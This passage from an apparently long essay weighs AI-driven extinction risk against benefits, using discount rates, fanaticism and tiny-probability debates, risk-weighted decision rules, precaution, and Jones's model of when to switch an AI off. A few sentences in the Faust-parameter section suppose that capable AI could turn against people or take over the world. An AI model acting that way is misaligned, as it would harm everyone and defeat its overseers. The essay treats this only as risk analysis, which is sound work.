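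But pure time preference is a poor remedy. In Dasgupta's model, raising *δ* to 1.5% still leaves people saving 62.5% of their income. Leaving *δ* at 0.1% and raising *η* to 2 lowers the figure to about 49%, because extra consumption then counts for less when it goes to future people, who are richer than those doing the saving. Cowen and Parfit would limit the sacrifice directly, by holding that no generation has to give up more than a certain amount. We can accept such a limit without pretending that what happens to later generations is less important. Besides, the sacrifice in the running example is very small, because refusing would deprive each living person of only a week.

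People also have special ties to those near them in time. Parents may care more about their children than about their descendants in 500 years, and a government may owe more to its present citizens. Cowen and Parfit accept that such ties can matter but doubt that they weaken by a constant percentage forever, since hardly anyone feels closer to the people of the year 4000 than to those of the year 5000. If the weight given to later people stops falling at some level, even a low one, the interests of people in a long future will still make up most of the total. Special ties also count for more when we hand out benefits than when we impose harms, so a father may spend his money on his own daughter but may not bury poison that will kill someone else's child.

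I find the case against pure time preference much stronger than the case for it. Its defenders have good reasons to limit how much people today must give up and to count an extra pound for less when it goes to a rich person, but neither reason makes a life less valuable because it comes later.

### Stern and Nordhaus

The dispute became public after the British government published the *Stern Review* on climate change in 2006. Its leader, the economist Nicholas Stern, called for immediate and deep cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his climate models, favored modest cuts at first and larger ones later. Much of the disagreement came from the discount rate:

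| | Pure time preference (*δ*) | *η* | Growth (*g*) | Discount rate (*r*) | Value now of $1,000 of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | About $250 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | About $5 |

Nordhaus thought the discount rate should match the returns that investors earn, and accused Stern of replacing the public's choices with his own ethics. Stern answered that we can't infer what we owe to future people from markets they can't trade in.

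Nordhaus illustrated the implications of Stern's figures by imagining a "wrinkle" in the climate that would do nothing until 2200 and then reduce world consumption by 0.1% every year, forever. By Stern's method, it would be worth giving up 56% of one year's world consumption today to remove it. If *δ* were 1.5% instead, with *η* still at 1, the figure would fall to about a third of 1%. The example is a fair warning about very low rates, though much of its force comes from the harm lasting forever and so affecting more people than have ever lived.

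Nordhaus's discount rate is 5.5% a year and Stern's is 1.4%. Pure time preference accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between them, though people often describe it as the source of their disagreement. The rest comes from how they adjust for rising wealth. That adjustment should not apply to the years of life lost in an extinction, because years of life do not lose value as people grow richer. Without it, Nordhaus's rate falls to 1.5% and Stern's to 0.1%.

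### What governments now prescribe

Both the British and the American rules have changed since the start of 2025, in opposite directions.

The British Treasury commissioned an independent review, which reported in June 2026. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) kept pure time preference at 0.5%, but noted that some views of welfare require zero and that there is little good evidence of what the public prefers. They lowered expected growth to 1.5% and raised *η* to 1.25. Subtracting 0.5% for possible rare economic disasters gave 1.875%. After comparing this figure with bond yields, a survey and other countries' rules, they settled on 2%. They then added 1% because most public projects pay off best when the economy is already doing well.

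The Treasury revised *The Green Book*, its manual for judging public spending, on 28 October 2026. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman is a professor, the headline discount rate is now 3%, and ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part.

The review also covered longer horizons, for which British practice has used lower rates since 2003 because the right rate is uncertain. Suppose it is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. A benefit 200 years away then has a weight of either 0.137 or 0.00006. The average of those weights corresponds to a rate of about 1.35%, rather than the 3% average of the two rates, because the 5% case adds almost nothing to the average weight. Freeman and Groom recommended 2.5% from year 31 and 2.25% from year 76. Beyond 125 years, they thought the results were too sensitive to small errors in the rate and advised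 analysing people's welfare directly. They gave the same advice for "transformational" projects, which may change the growth rate of the whole economy.

The United States has returned to higher discount rates. Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the guidance for judging federal regulations, agencies use 3% and 7%. A 2023 revision lowered the default to 2%, with still lower rates for the distant future, as the law firm Bergeson & Campbell summarized it. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) rescinded the revision in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Two months later, in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, OMB director Vought (2025) replaced the 2023 guidance on public spending with the 1992 version, which has a standard rate of 7%. The rates that OMB (2026) published in March apply to narrower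 questions, such as whether to lease or buy.

The 7% rate roughly reflects the pre-tax return on private investment, so it measures what the money could earn elsewhere, not how much future people matter. The reinstated circular says that society might not be justified in favoring present generations the way people favor their own present consumption. Under the circular, agencies may test a lower rate when a rule has important effects on later generations.

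### Discounting the week

To apply these rates to the running example, suppose that without the catastrophe the population would stay at 8 billion forever, and that every future year of life counts, whoever lives it. Each year then contains one year of life for every person alive today. Discounted at a rate *r*, these years add up to 1/*r* years per person alive today, which is about 33 years at 3% and 1,000 years at 0.1%.

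The policy adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing all this, so the expected loss is 0.0001/*r* years per living person. The gain is a week, or about 0.019 years. The two are equal when *r* is 0.0001/0.019, or about 0.5%. In the table, the lost years are those that would follow an extinction today, assuming that each living person would otherwise have had exactly 40 more:

| Discount rate | Years lost by people now alive | Years lost by people born later | Expected loss under the policy | Is the week worth it? |
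|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 13 | 1 | 0.5 days | Yes |
| 3% | 23 | 10 | 1.2 days | Yes |
| 1.5% | 30 | 37 | 2.4 days | Yes |
| 0.5% | 36 | 164 | 7.3 days | Just short |
| 0.1% | 39 | 961 | 36.5 days | No |

*All years are discounted and expressed per living person.*

Raising the discount rate from 0.1% to 3% removes 99% of the loss to later generations but only about 40% of the loss to people now alive. People now alive would die immediately, so their loss is discounted only because some of the years they would lose are decades away. If we counted deaths instead of years, their loss would not be discounted at all.

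The rows for 1.5% and 0.1% match the pure time preference of Nordhaus and Stern, so they would disagree about the policy even leaving economic growth aside. The Treasury's 0.5% falls almost exactly on the dividing line. The calculation assumes that people enjoy the week immediately. If they enjoyed it 40 years from now, the line would move to about 0.7%.

The time limit on an appraisal can matter as much as the discount rate. British appraisals have had a limit of 125 years since 2018, according to HM Treasury's background to the review. Lives after the cutoff get a weight of zero, which is a harsher discount than any rate in the table. With that limit and no discounting before it, the expected loss is about 4.6 days, so the policy passes.

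Discounting matters much less when the risk is as large as many people think it is for AI. If the policy added a 1-in-100 chance of extinction, the expected loss would be about four months at a 3% discount rate and more than seven weeks at 7%. The week would be worth the risk only at a rate above 50% a year. Discounting can remove nearly all of humanity's future from the calculation, but not the immediate deaths of 8 billion people, which are enough to reject the policy at that level of risk.

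### Extinction as a reason to discount

Stern rejected pure time preference in the strict sense. His 0.1% a year was an allowance for the chance that humanity would not survive, and it implies about a 9.5% chance of extinction over a century. This seems the least controversial reason to discount, because a benefit is worth nothing if nobody is there to receive it. The allowance works well for a hospital or a sea wall, which hardly affects whether humanity survives, but badly for a policy that may itself cause extinction.

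Including extinction risk in the discount rate can hide a policy's main harm. An official who compares two options normally discounts both at the same rate. Suppose that a new technology would permanently raise the yearly chance of extinction from 0.1% to 0.2%. Humanity can expect another 1,000 years without it and only 500 with it. But if the official includes extinction risk in the discount rate and uses 0.2% for both options, each future appears to be worth 500 years, and the technology doesn't appear to shorten humanity's future at all. The official has assumed that humanity faces the added danger whether or not anyone builds the technology. To avoid this mistake, we have to treat survival as one of the outcomes that the choice affects, as the running example does, and include in the discount rate only the risks that the choice doesn't change.

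Even then, we may be able to change the other risks. If we reject pure time preference and the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, the policy in the running example has an expected loss of about 37 days per person, and we should refuse it. If the background risk is 1% a year, the expected loss is under four days and we should accept. A government that had carelessly let the danger grow tenfold could use its own failure to justify taking more risks. This arithmetic, which is the same as in Thorstad's model, is correct if nobody can reduce the background risk, but if the government can, the short future is partly its own choice.

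The same mistake can make safety look like a poor investment when a government considers one danger at a time. Suppose two technologies each add 0.5 percentage points to a background annual risk of 0.1%. Humanity can expect about 91 more years. Making one technology safe raises this to 167 years, a gain of 76. Making both safe raises it to 1,000 years, a gain of 909, or twelve times as much. An official who assesses each technology separately, and discounts for the danger from the other, will find a gain of only 76 years each time.

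The British review avoids part of this problem. The Treasury's old 1% for catastrophic risk combined the risk of human extinction, individual mortality and the chance that a project becomes obsolete, in unspecified proportions. Freeman and Groom kept the 1% but justified it instead as a premium for the ordinary economic risk of public projects. They treated disasters as a reason to lower the rate, because the survivors of a war or a depression would be poor and would need help more than we do. For programs that pay off mainly in such times, such as preparing for pandemics, they recommended a rate of 1.5%. Because this reasoning depends on there being survivors, it supports spending more on protection against an AI disaster that leaves most people alive but poorer, but it can't be used to value preventing one that kills everyone.

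## Can a chance be too small to matter?

If later lives count as much as present ones, extinction can be so great a loss that even a minute chance of it outweighs everything else. With 10¹⁶ future people at stake, an extra week of life for everyone now alive is not worth a 1 in 6 billion risk of extinction. Bostrom's estimates of how many people could live in a settled supercluster are far larger. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, notes that under some of them even a 10⁻³⁰ probability of extinction means trillions of expected deaths. He suspects that whenever he crosses a street, his chance of setting off a global catastrophe is greater than that, since wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War. Taken literally, the calculation would rule out crossing the street, though staying at home might be no safer.

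Expected value multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, so a large enough benefit can make up for a tiny chance of getting it. *Expected Value Fanaticism* compares a charity that is sure to save one life with another that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second saves ten lives on average, and many people would choose it. But a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10 trillion lives also saves ten on average. *Fanaticism* is the view that a chance of a large enough good can outweigh any sure good, however small the chance.

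### Fifty thousand deals with the devil

Fanaticism is surprisingly hard to avoid, even though it sounds absurd. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a case in which you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has a 99.9% chance of working. You accept, and he keeps offering swaps, each for ten times as many years and a 0.1% smaller chance of getting them.

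| Swaps | Years of life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 6,900 | 10⁶⁹⁰⁰ | 0.1% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each swap seems worth making, yet someone who makes them all will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of risky choices must accept one of three things:

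- **Recklessness**, their name for fanaticism, which means taking all the deals.
- **Timidity**, which means that at some point a tiny drop in probability outweighs any increase in the prize, however large.
- **Intransitivity**, which means that each ticket can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

The same choice arises for losses. A fanatic about losses would accept the certainty of a terrible harm to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently worse one.

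The most natural timid view is that value has an upper limit. If a million happy years are already almost as good as any number could be, more years cannot make up for more risk. The final value that Frick sees in humanity's survival could have such a limit. Beckstead and Thomas find an upper limit hard to believe when the good is other people's lives. They find it even harder to believe that the badness of suffering has a limit, since another year of misery seems just as bad however many came before it.

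They also give a step-by-step argument against timidity. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. An engineer can redesign it to save 10,000, but in 1% of the cases where the original would have worked, a fault will occur and it will save only 999. This is plainly an improvement. A second redesign saves 100,000 lives, or 998 if the fault occurs. After a thousand redesigns, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and saves nobody if the fault occurs. A timid theory may imply that this machine is no better than the original, although each redesign saves ten times as many lives when the machine works properly and only one fewer when the fault occurs.

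### The case for fanaticism

Most people who accept fanatical conclusions do so because they think we should maximize expected value. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) tries to support these conclusions without that assumption. In its main example, you can spend $2,000 on bed nets that will certainly save one person from malaria, or on research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. Wilkinson shares the intuition that you should buy the nets, but thinks the alternatives to fanaticism are worse.

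One of his arguments concerns scale. Suppose that a one-in-a-billion chance of saving enough lives is better than saving one person for certain, but that no number of lives at those odds is better than saving 1,000 people for certain. Then multiplying the lives at stake in the first choice by 1,000 changes the answer, even though the odds and proportions stay the same. An opponent of fanaticism can avoid this by saying that one-in-a-billion odds are never better than any sure benefit, however small. But then there must be two probabilities, as close together as we like, where an astronomical benefit at the lower one is no better than a trivial benefit at the higher one.

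Another argument is that if value has a ceiling, the importance of helping people today depends on how close the world already is to that ceiling, which in turn depends on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. An official deciding whether to risk extinction might therefore need to find this out first. Some theories avoid this dependence, but Wilkinson argues that they then fail to rank some options, even though they would give the same ranking whatever we learned about the past.

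These are serious drawbacks, though the arguments rely on the total view. Someone who rejects that view may not mind if the value of saving a life depends on what else the world contains.

Wilkinson also distrusts the intuition against fanaticism, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. In another, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. This evidence is more relevant to AI than to positronium, because the risks people neglected are about the size of those that forecasters discuss for AI.

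Fanaticism also has problems. In a dialogue that opens *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022), Satan persuades Pascal to let everyone on Earth suffer for fifty years in return for a minute chance of creating a vast number of happy planets. Satan repeats the offer and Pascal keeps accepting, so people on Earth will almost certainly suffer until the Sun destroys the planet. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a fanatic must also prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. Wilkinson, in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that the possible values of humanity's future may be spread so widely that their average is undefined. If so, we could never use expected value alone to rank one real option above another.

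The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) that we can set decision theory aside when it fails at huge values, since people managed without it for most of history. This is sensible advice about bargains with the devil, but it is less useful to a government, which has to know how large the values can get before the theory fails.

### Ignoring small chances

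Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that we should treat probabilities below some threshold as zero, whatever is at stake. Nicholas Smith, in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014), argues only that we are permitted to.

Proposed thresholds for ignoring a risk vary enormously. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, because a man of 56 had that chance of dying within a day and reasonable people ignore it. His contemporary Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, and Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion. The risk in the running example equals Buffon's threshold, but it is 14 times Condorcet's and 200 billion times Monton's. Buffon's example also shows the danger of ignoring a risk one day at a time. A man who faces a 1-in-10,000 chance of death every day has about a 3.6% chance of dying within a year, which may well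 be enough for him to buy life insurance.

Smith argues that nobody can calculate exact probabilities for everything, so any rule must tolerate small errors, including the rule that we may ignore events with no chance of happening. Wilkinson replies that the resulting rule, that we may ignore small probabilities, would need the same tolerance. If we may ignore anything below one in a million, we may also ignore anything below two in a million, then three, and eventually everything.

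Monton argues that maximizing expected value works well only over a long run of choices, and that each of us lives only once. Wilkinson answers that the world contains countless people making choices, so their gains and losses can average out even if one person's don't. This answer holds for charities but not for extinction, because no later choice can make up for one that kills everyone.

Kosonen collects further objections. No threshold excludes only the absurd bargains, since a chance just above it can still outweigh any sure good. We also have to decide what counts as one outcome. A 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction is above Buffon's threshold, but someone could divide it into twenty ways of dying, each with a 1-in-20,000 chance, and ignore them all. Grouping outcomes by how good or bad they are helps here. But *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) points out that some lotteries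 contain only improbable outcomes, none of which we should ignore, and argues that one way of allowing for them brings fanaticism back.

Ignoring risks below a threshold also means ignoring the differences between them. Barrington (2022) observes in *Deontological decision theory* that someone who ignores unlikely possibilities will be indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a risk of something bad and an equal risk of something far worse. Under Buffon's rule, a 1-in-20,000 chance of killing everyone would be no worse than a 1-in-20,000 chance of killing one person.

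Kosonen describes another problem for the related proposal that we should ignore whatever we know will not happen. In one example, you hold a lottery ticket that pays a modest prize if you guess at least five of seven numbers. If you do, someone will offer to exchange it for a ticket that pays a great prize for guessing all seven. Today you are sure that you won't guess all seven, so the second ticket looks worthless. But once you have five right, seven will seem possible, and you will accept the exchange. Foreseeing this, you would pay now to prevent the offer, even though you could keep your ticket for nothing by declining the offer. People who use a threshold can make similar mistakes, because a chance that is negligible today may not be negligible later. This could easily happen with a disaster that requires several safeguards to fail one after another.

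### Small chances add up

The most important objection for public policy is that many negligible risks can together make a disaster likely. If each of *n* decisions adds an independent risk *p* that everyone dies, the probability that humanity survives them all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Risk per decision | Chance of extinction after 100 decisions | Decisions until extinction is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
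| 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | About 693,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 6,932 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 693 |
| 1% | 63% | 69 |
| 2% | 87% | 35 |
| 10% | Over 99.99% | 7 |

The benefits of the running example also add up, so even a long series of such policies can be a good bet for people now alive. But accepting a risk in return for a large benefit is different from treating the risk as zero. Buffon's rule would let an official split the policy into two halves, each offering half a week and adding a 1-in-20,000 risk, and approve both as if they were safe. Repeating this would eventually lead to extinction, and none of the assessments would ever include the risk.

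The same mistake can prevent people from averting a disaster. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many separate defense systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. Suppose there are 100,000 systems and each has an independent 1-in-20,000 chance. If all of them fire, the chance of stopping the asteroid is over 99%. But if every operator ignores a chance that small, no system fires and the asteroid kills everyone.

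An obvious fix is to apply the threshold to a whole series of choices instead of to each one. Pruss (2022) proposes this for someone who is offered the same small chance of a huge benefit again and again during an eternal life. Turning down every offer would almost certainly mean missing the benefit, but always accepting gives a chance of getting it that is too large to ignore.

Judging choices together is better than judging each one separately, but the result then depends on which choices we group. Someone operating an anti-asteroid system would have to fire it if there were thousands of other systems, but could ignore the asteroid if there were none, even though their own system would have the same chance of success in both cases. Similarly, an AI company could count the risk from one model, all its own models or every company's models. If we count everything that might cause extinction,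 the total risk will almost never be small enough to ignore, so the threshold will rarely affect our decisions.

### The Faust parameter

People who worry about AI sometimes ask each other how much risk they would accept. In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, defined a person's *Faust parameter* as the highest probability of an existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

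This was not his estimate of the danger from AI, as he explained in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (Aaronson, 2023) after many readers took it that way. However, he also put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2%. He thought it was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favored going ahead with extreme caution. By 2025 he had become more worried. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his response to the book of that name by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he said he was convinced that governments needed to be more cautious.

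A 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths among people now alive, or an expected loss of more than nine months of life per person. Häggström uses the term "Faust parameter" more generally, for the extinction risk that someone would accept from continued AI development. He gives no exact figure for his own, but says it is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the present risk, which he puts at well over 10%.

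He also warns against applying the 2% figure to each new model. If a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, which OpenAI was about to release when he wrote, it should also be acceptable for GPT-6, GPT-7 and each new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. After a few dozen releases at that risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct. To keep the total risk below 2% over 35 equally risky releases, each could carry a risk of at most about 1 in 1,700.

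This arithmetic assumes that the risks from successive models are independent, which they may not be. Suppose there is a 2% chance that every sufficiently capable AI will turn against people, and a 98% chance that none will. If the first such system proves harmless, the next 34 add no risk, so the total stays at 2%. But the good behavior of a model too weak to take over the world is little evidence about one strong enough to do so, so a record of harmless releases is reassuring only if the new model resembles the old ones. It is therefore safest to use a Faust parameter as a limit on the whole course of development, including other companies' releases.

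### Giving more weight to the worst

A sure gain of 20 years has the same expected value as an even chance of gaining 40. Many people would take the sure gain, and they may also think that decisions affecting everyone should give extra weight to the worst outcomes. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a rule for this in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). The rule starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function *r* of the probability of doing at least that well. If *r*(*p*) is *p*, the rule gives expected value. If *r*(*p*) is *p*², the rule is risk-averse, and an even chance of gaining 40 years is worth only as much as a sure gain of 10.

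In the running example, the worst outcome is death now, with no days left to live. The better outcome is 14,607 days, or 40 years and a week, with a probability of 0.9999:

- Without the policy, each person has 14,600 days.
- With it, the expected value is 0.9999 × 14,607, or about 14,605.5 days.
- Squaring the probability of survival gives 0.9998 × 14,607, or about 14,604.1 days.

Squaring the probability of survival roughly doubles the weight of the loss, from 1.5 days to 2.9, but the policy still passes, with a net gain of about four days. The highest acceptable risk falls from 1 in 2,090 to about 1 in 4,200. To reject the policy, we would have to raise the probability of survival to nearly the fifth power. Someone that averse to risk would value a 50% chance of ten more years of life the same as only about four months for certain.

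The result also depends on whether we apply the rule to each person's prospects or to humanity's total years of life. If everyone's risk were independent, the total would be almost certain, so a rule applied to the total would count an average loss of only 1.5 days per person. If everyone would die together, the rule would count nearly twice that loss. This fits the common feeling that a shared catastrophe is worse, but it is the opposite of what an ex post theorist who discounts complaints would conclude.

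Risk aversion of this kind doesn't prevent fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas note that if value has no ceiling, a large enough prize can overcome any reduction in the weight of its probability. Squaring turns one in a million into one in a trillion, but a prize worth more than a trillion times the certain benefit would still outweigh it.

Risk aversion does not always favor preventing extinction. In *Effective Altruism, Risk, and Human Extinction* (2022), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that a risk-averse person who accepts the total view may have reason to hasten extinction. A long future could contain vast misery instead of happiness, and extinction would rule out both. Suppose, for example, that humanity has a 65% chance of a long happy future, worth 1, and a 35% chance of an equally long miserable one, worth −1, while extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is 0.3.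 But a risk-averse person might give the happy future less weight by squaring its probability. Survival is then worth −1 + (0.65² × 2), or about −0.16, which is worse than extinction.

The argument needs a substantial chance of a future so bad that it would have been better for nobody to live in it. If the happy future were more than about 71% likely in this example, even the risk-averse rule would favor survival. The argument also depends on counting possible future people, so it gives someone who counts only the living no reason to welcome extinction. Still, on the total view, caution about risk may not lead to caution about extinction, though people often assume the two go together.

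### Precaution

As the power in Buchak's rule rises, the rule approaches *maximin* for uncertain choices, which means picking the option with the best worst outcome. (The rule of doing the most for the worst off is also called maximin.) Maximin doesn't rule out the policy in the running example, because everyone might die with or without it. If crossing a street has some chance of causing a global catastrophe, as Häggström believes, then every option has the same worst outcome and maximin gives no reason to prefer one over another.

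Precautionary principles are less extreme. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. This permits them to act on an uncertain threat but doesn't specify how much they should do. A stronger version puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the danger. Häggström takes this position on AI, and thinks developers should have to show convincingly that a model's risk is small before they release it.

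He compares AI with the first nuclear test. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the problem and found this very unlikely, but they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". The test had already gone ahead in July 1945, and we now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited. On the stronger principle, the physicists would still have been wrong to proceed if their evidence at the time was not good enough.

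The main objection is that stopping a technology can be dangerous too. Aaronson's example is the campaign against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. He argues that the activists, who thought they were protecting the world, made nuclear power more expensive, which increased dependence on fossil fuels and worsened climate change. Delaying AI might similarly leave humanity exposed for longer to pandemics or wars that AI could help prevent. A principle that forbids any action with a chance of catastrophe would then forbid both building AI and delaying it.

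This objection defeats a precautionary principle that examines only one option, but it doesn't show that the dangers are equal. Suppose a ten-year delay would reduce the risk of extinction from AI by one percentage point, and that AI would remove every other extinction risk as soon as it arrived. The delay would still make extinction less likely unless those other risks exceeded about 1% per decade, or nearly 10% per century. Delay would also do other harm, above all through the deaths of people whom AI might have saved. But we can usually end a delay that turns out to be a mistake, and we can't reverse extinction. That is a good reason to demand stronger evidence for going ahead than for waiting, while still taking the harm from waiting into account.

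### If the risk is several percent

Fanaticism and thresholds matter much less if AI adds several percentage points to the risk of extinction. A 5% risk is 500 times Buffon's threshold. Even the 0.12% that sceptical forecasters gave for an existential catastrophe is 12 times that threshold. People can take a 5% chance of death seriously without accepting the devil's bargains or counting people in distant galaxies. For a similar reason, Kosonen argues that ignoring tiny probabilities does not undermine the case for giving priority to the far future, though it may change which projects people should support.

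Attitudes to risk still matter. If we count only the living and assume that each would otherwise have 40 more years, the table shows how much extra healthy life AI would have to give each survivor to justify the risk:

| Added risk of extinction | Expected value | Probability of survival squared |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 months | 20 months |
| 5% | 2.1 years | 4.3 years |
| 10% | 4.4 years | 9.4 years |

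A benefit of three years per person would justify a 5% risk under the first rule but not the second. Readers also need to know what period or decision an estimate covers. A 5% risk over the whole development of AI is very different from 5% a year, which would compound to about 40% over a decade.

Thresholds still matter for individuals, because one person can usually change a large risk only slightly. A donation that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion saves eight living people on average. The donor should ignore a reduction that small under Buffon's rule, but not under Monton's. But like the asteroid operators, donors who each ignore such small reductions may together leave a large risk in place.

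## How much extinction risk is economic growth worth?

People who want AI soon often expect it to make everyone much richer. To compare extra income with a risk of death, economists use an exchange rate based on what people pay to avoid small dangers.

### The price of a small risk

Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to reduce their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call this $10 million the *value of a statistical life*. The US Environmental Protection Agency, which gives this example in *Mortality Risk Valuation*, warns that the figure is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person.

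Researchers estimate the figure by asking people, or by observing how much more employers pay for dangerous work and how much customers spend on smoke alarms. The central value in EPA (2024) is $10.7 million in 2022 prices. It is based on 26 estimates ranging from $1.3 million to $30 million, all published between 1974 and 1991.

The method adds up benefits across people without restriction. A million people who each avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death count for as much as one person who avoids certain death. The method also evaluates policies ex ante, by what each person would pay to lower their own risk. A policy passes if the people who gain could in principle compensate those who lose, whether or not they do.

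At $10 million per life, avoiding the 1-in-10,000 risk in the running example is worth $1,000 to each person. If people have 40 years left, a year of life is worth $250,000 and the extra week about $4,800. The policy passes by the same ratio as before because the benefit and the potential loss are both time alive, but the dollar value of a life does affect the result when the benefit is money.

The value of a statistical life is most reliable for small risks. EPA rules typically reduce a person's risk of death by at most 1 in 1,000 a year. Someone who would pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death probably can't pay $10 million to avoid certain death, and might not accept any sum to die. Much of the argument about AI concerns risks of several percent, and nobody has observed what people would pay to avoid risks that large.

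### When to switch AI off

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones imagined an AI that, while it runs, raises everyone's consumption (spending on goods and services) at a yearly rate *g* but carries a yearly risk *δ* of killing everyone. To maximize expected well-being, a planner has to decide how many years, *T*, to run it.

For simplicity, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors keep their higher consumption forever. Let *u*(*c*) be the well-being that a person gets from a year with consumption *c*. Expected well-being is then

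exp(−*δT*) × (*N*/*ρ*) × *u*(*c*)

The first term is the chance of survival, with exp standing for the exponential function. *N* is the population and *ρ* the rate at which the planner discounts the future. Running the AI for one more year has two effects per person:

- It loses *δ* × *u*(*c*), the chance of extinction times the well-being at stake.
- It gains *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the well-being from one more dollar.

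The planner stops when the two are equal, which happens when

*u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g*/*δ*

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States it is about 6, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and Jones put average consumption at about $40,000.

Population and the discount rate don't affect this result. Later generations would lose their lives in an extinction, but they would also enjoy the higher consumption if humanity survives, so a longer future raises the potential loss and the gain equally. The size of the future mattered so much in the running example because the week goes only to people now alive. If the policy instead raised consumption permanently, an increase of 0.06%, or $24 a year for the average American, would be enough to justify a 1-in-10,000 risk.

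If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, *g*/*δ* is 10. That is more than 6, so the planner switches the AI on. As people grow richer, an extra dollar does less for them, so a year of life is worth more dollars. The planner stops when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. If the risk is 2% a year, *g*/*δ* is only 5 and the planner never starts. Jones made up both risks for illustration, and nobody can measure the danger from AI accurately enough to tell 1% from 2%.

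How long the AI runs depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which Jones calls *γ* (the same quantity as *η* in the Ramsey rule). When *γ* is 1, well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount. The value of a year of life is then 6 + ln(*c*), where *c* is consumption relative to today's. For that value to reach 10, consumption has to grow about 55-fold, which takes 40 years at 10% a year. Humanity's chance of surviving those years is exp(−0.4), or 67%.

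When *γ* is 2, the value of a year of life is 7*c* − 1. It reaches 10 after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by only 57%.

| *γ* | Consumption when AI stops (today = 1) | Years of AI | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 1.25 | 3.8 | 13 | 13% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

The second row applies Jones's formula to the value that Freeman and Groom recommended to the British Treasury. A modest disagreement among economists about how much a pound is worth to a rich person would therefore lead them to very different conclusions about how much extinction risk to accept.

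### What infinite wealth is worth

When *γ* is 2, a year at today's average consumption gives a well-being of 6 on Jones's scale, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. Infinite wealth would therefore raise well-being by only a sixth. Someone offered a gamble between infinite wealth and death, with no other way of getting richer, should accept at most a 1-in-7 chance of death.

Jones also worked out a more realistic case, in which the planner either adopts AI permanently, at a one-time risk, or never adopts it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. When *γ* is 2, this growth would eventually provide half of what infinite wealth adds, so the highest acceptable risk falls from 1 in 7 to 1 in 14, or about 7%. When *γ* is 3, the highest acceptable risk is 2.6%.

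When *γ* is 1 or less, well-being has no ceiling. Infinite wealth then justifies any risk short of certain extinction, which is fanaticism. Jones finds this unappealing, and I think he is right to prefer a ceiling here. Even someone who rejects a ceiling on the value of other people's lives can believe there is a limit to what money can do for one person.

In an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, Tom Houlden mentions the economist Philip Trammell's objection that new products may raise the ceiling. A thousand years ago, even a king with unlimited money couldn't buy antibiotics, so his life was worse than it could have been today. If AI speeds up invention, it may give people new kinds of products as well as more of what already exists. This is a good reason to distrust the exact ceiling, though ordinary growth also brings new products.

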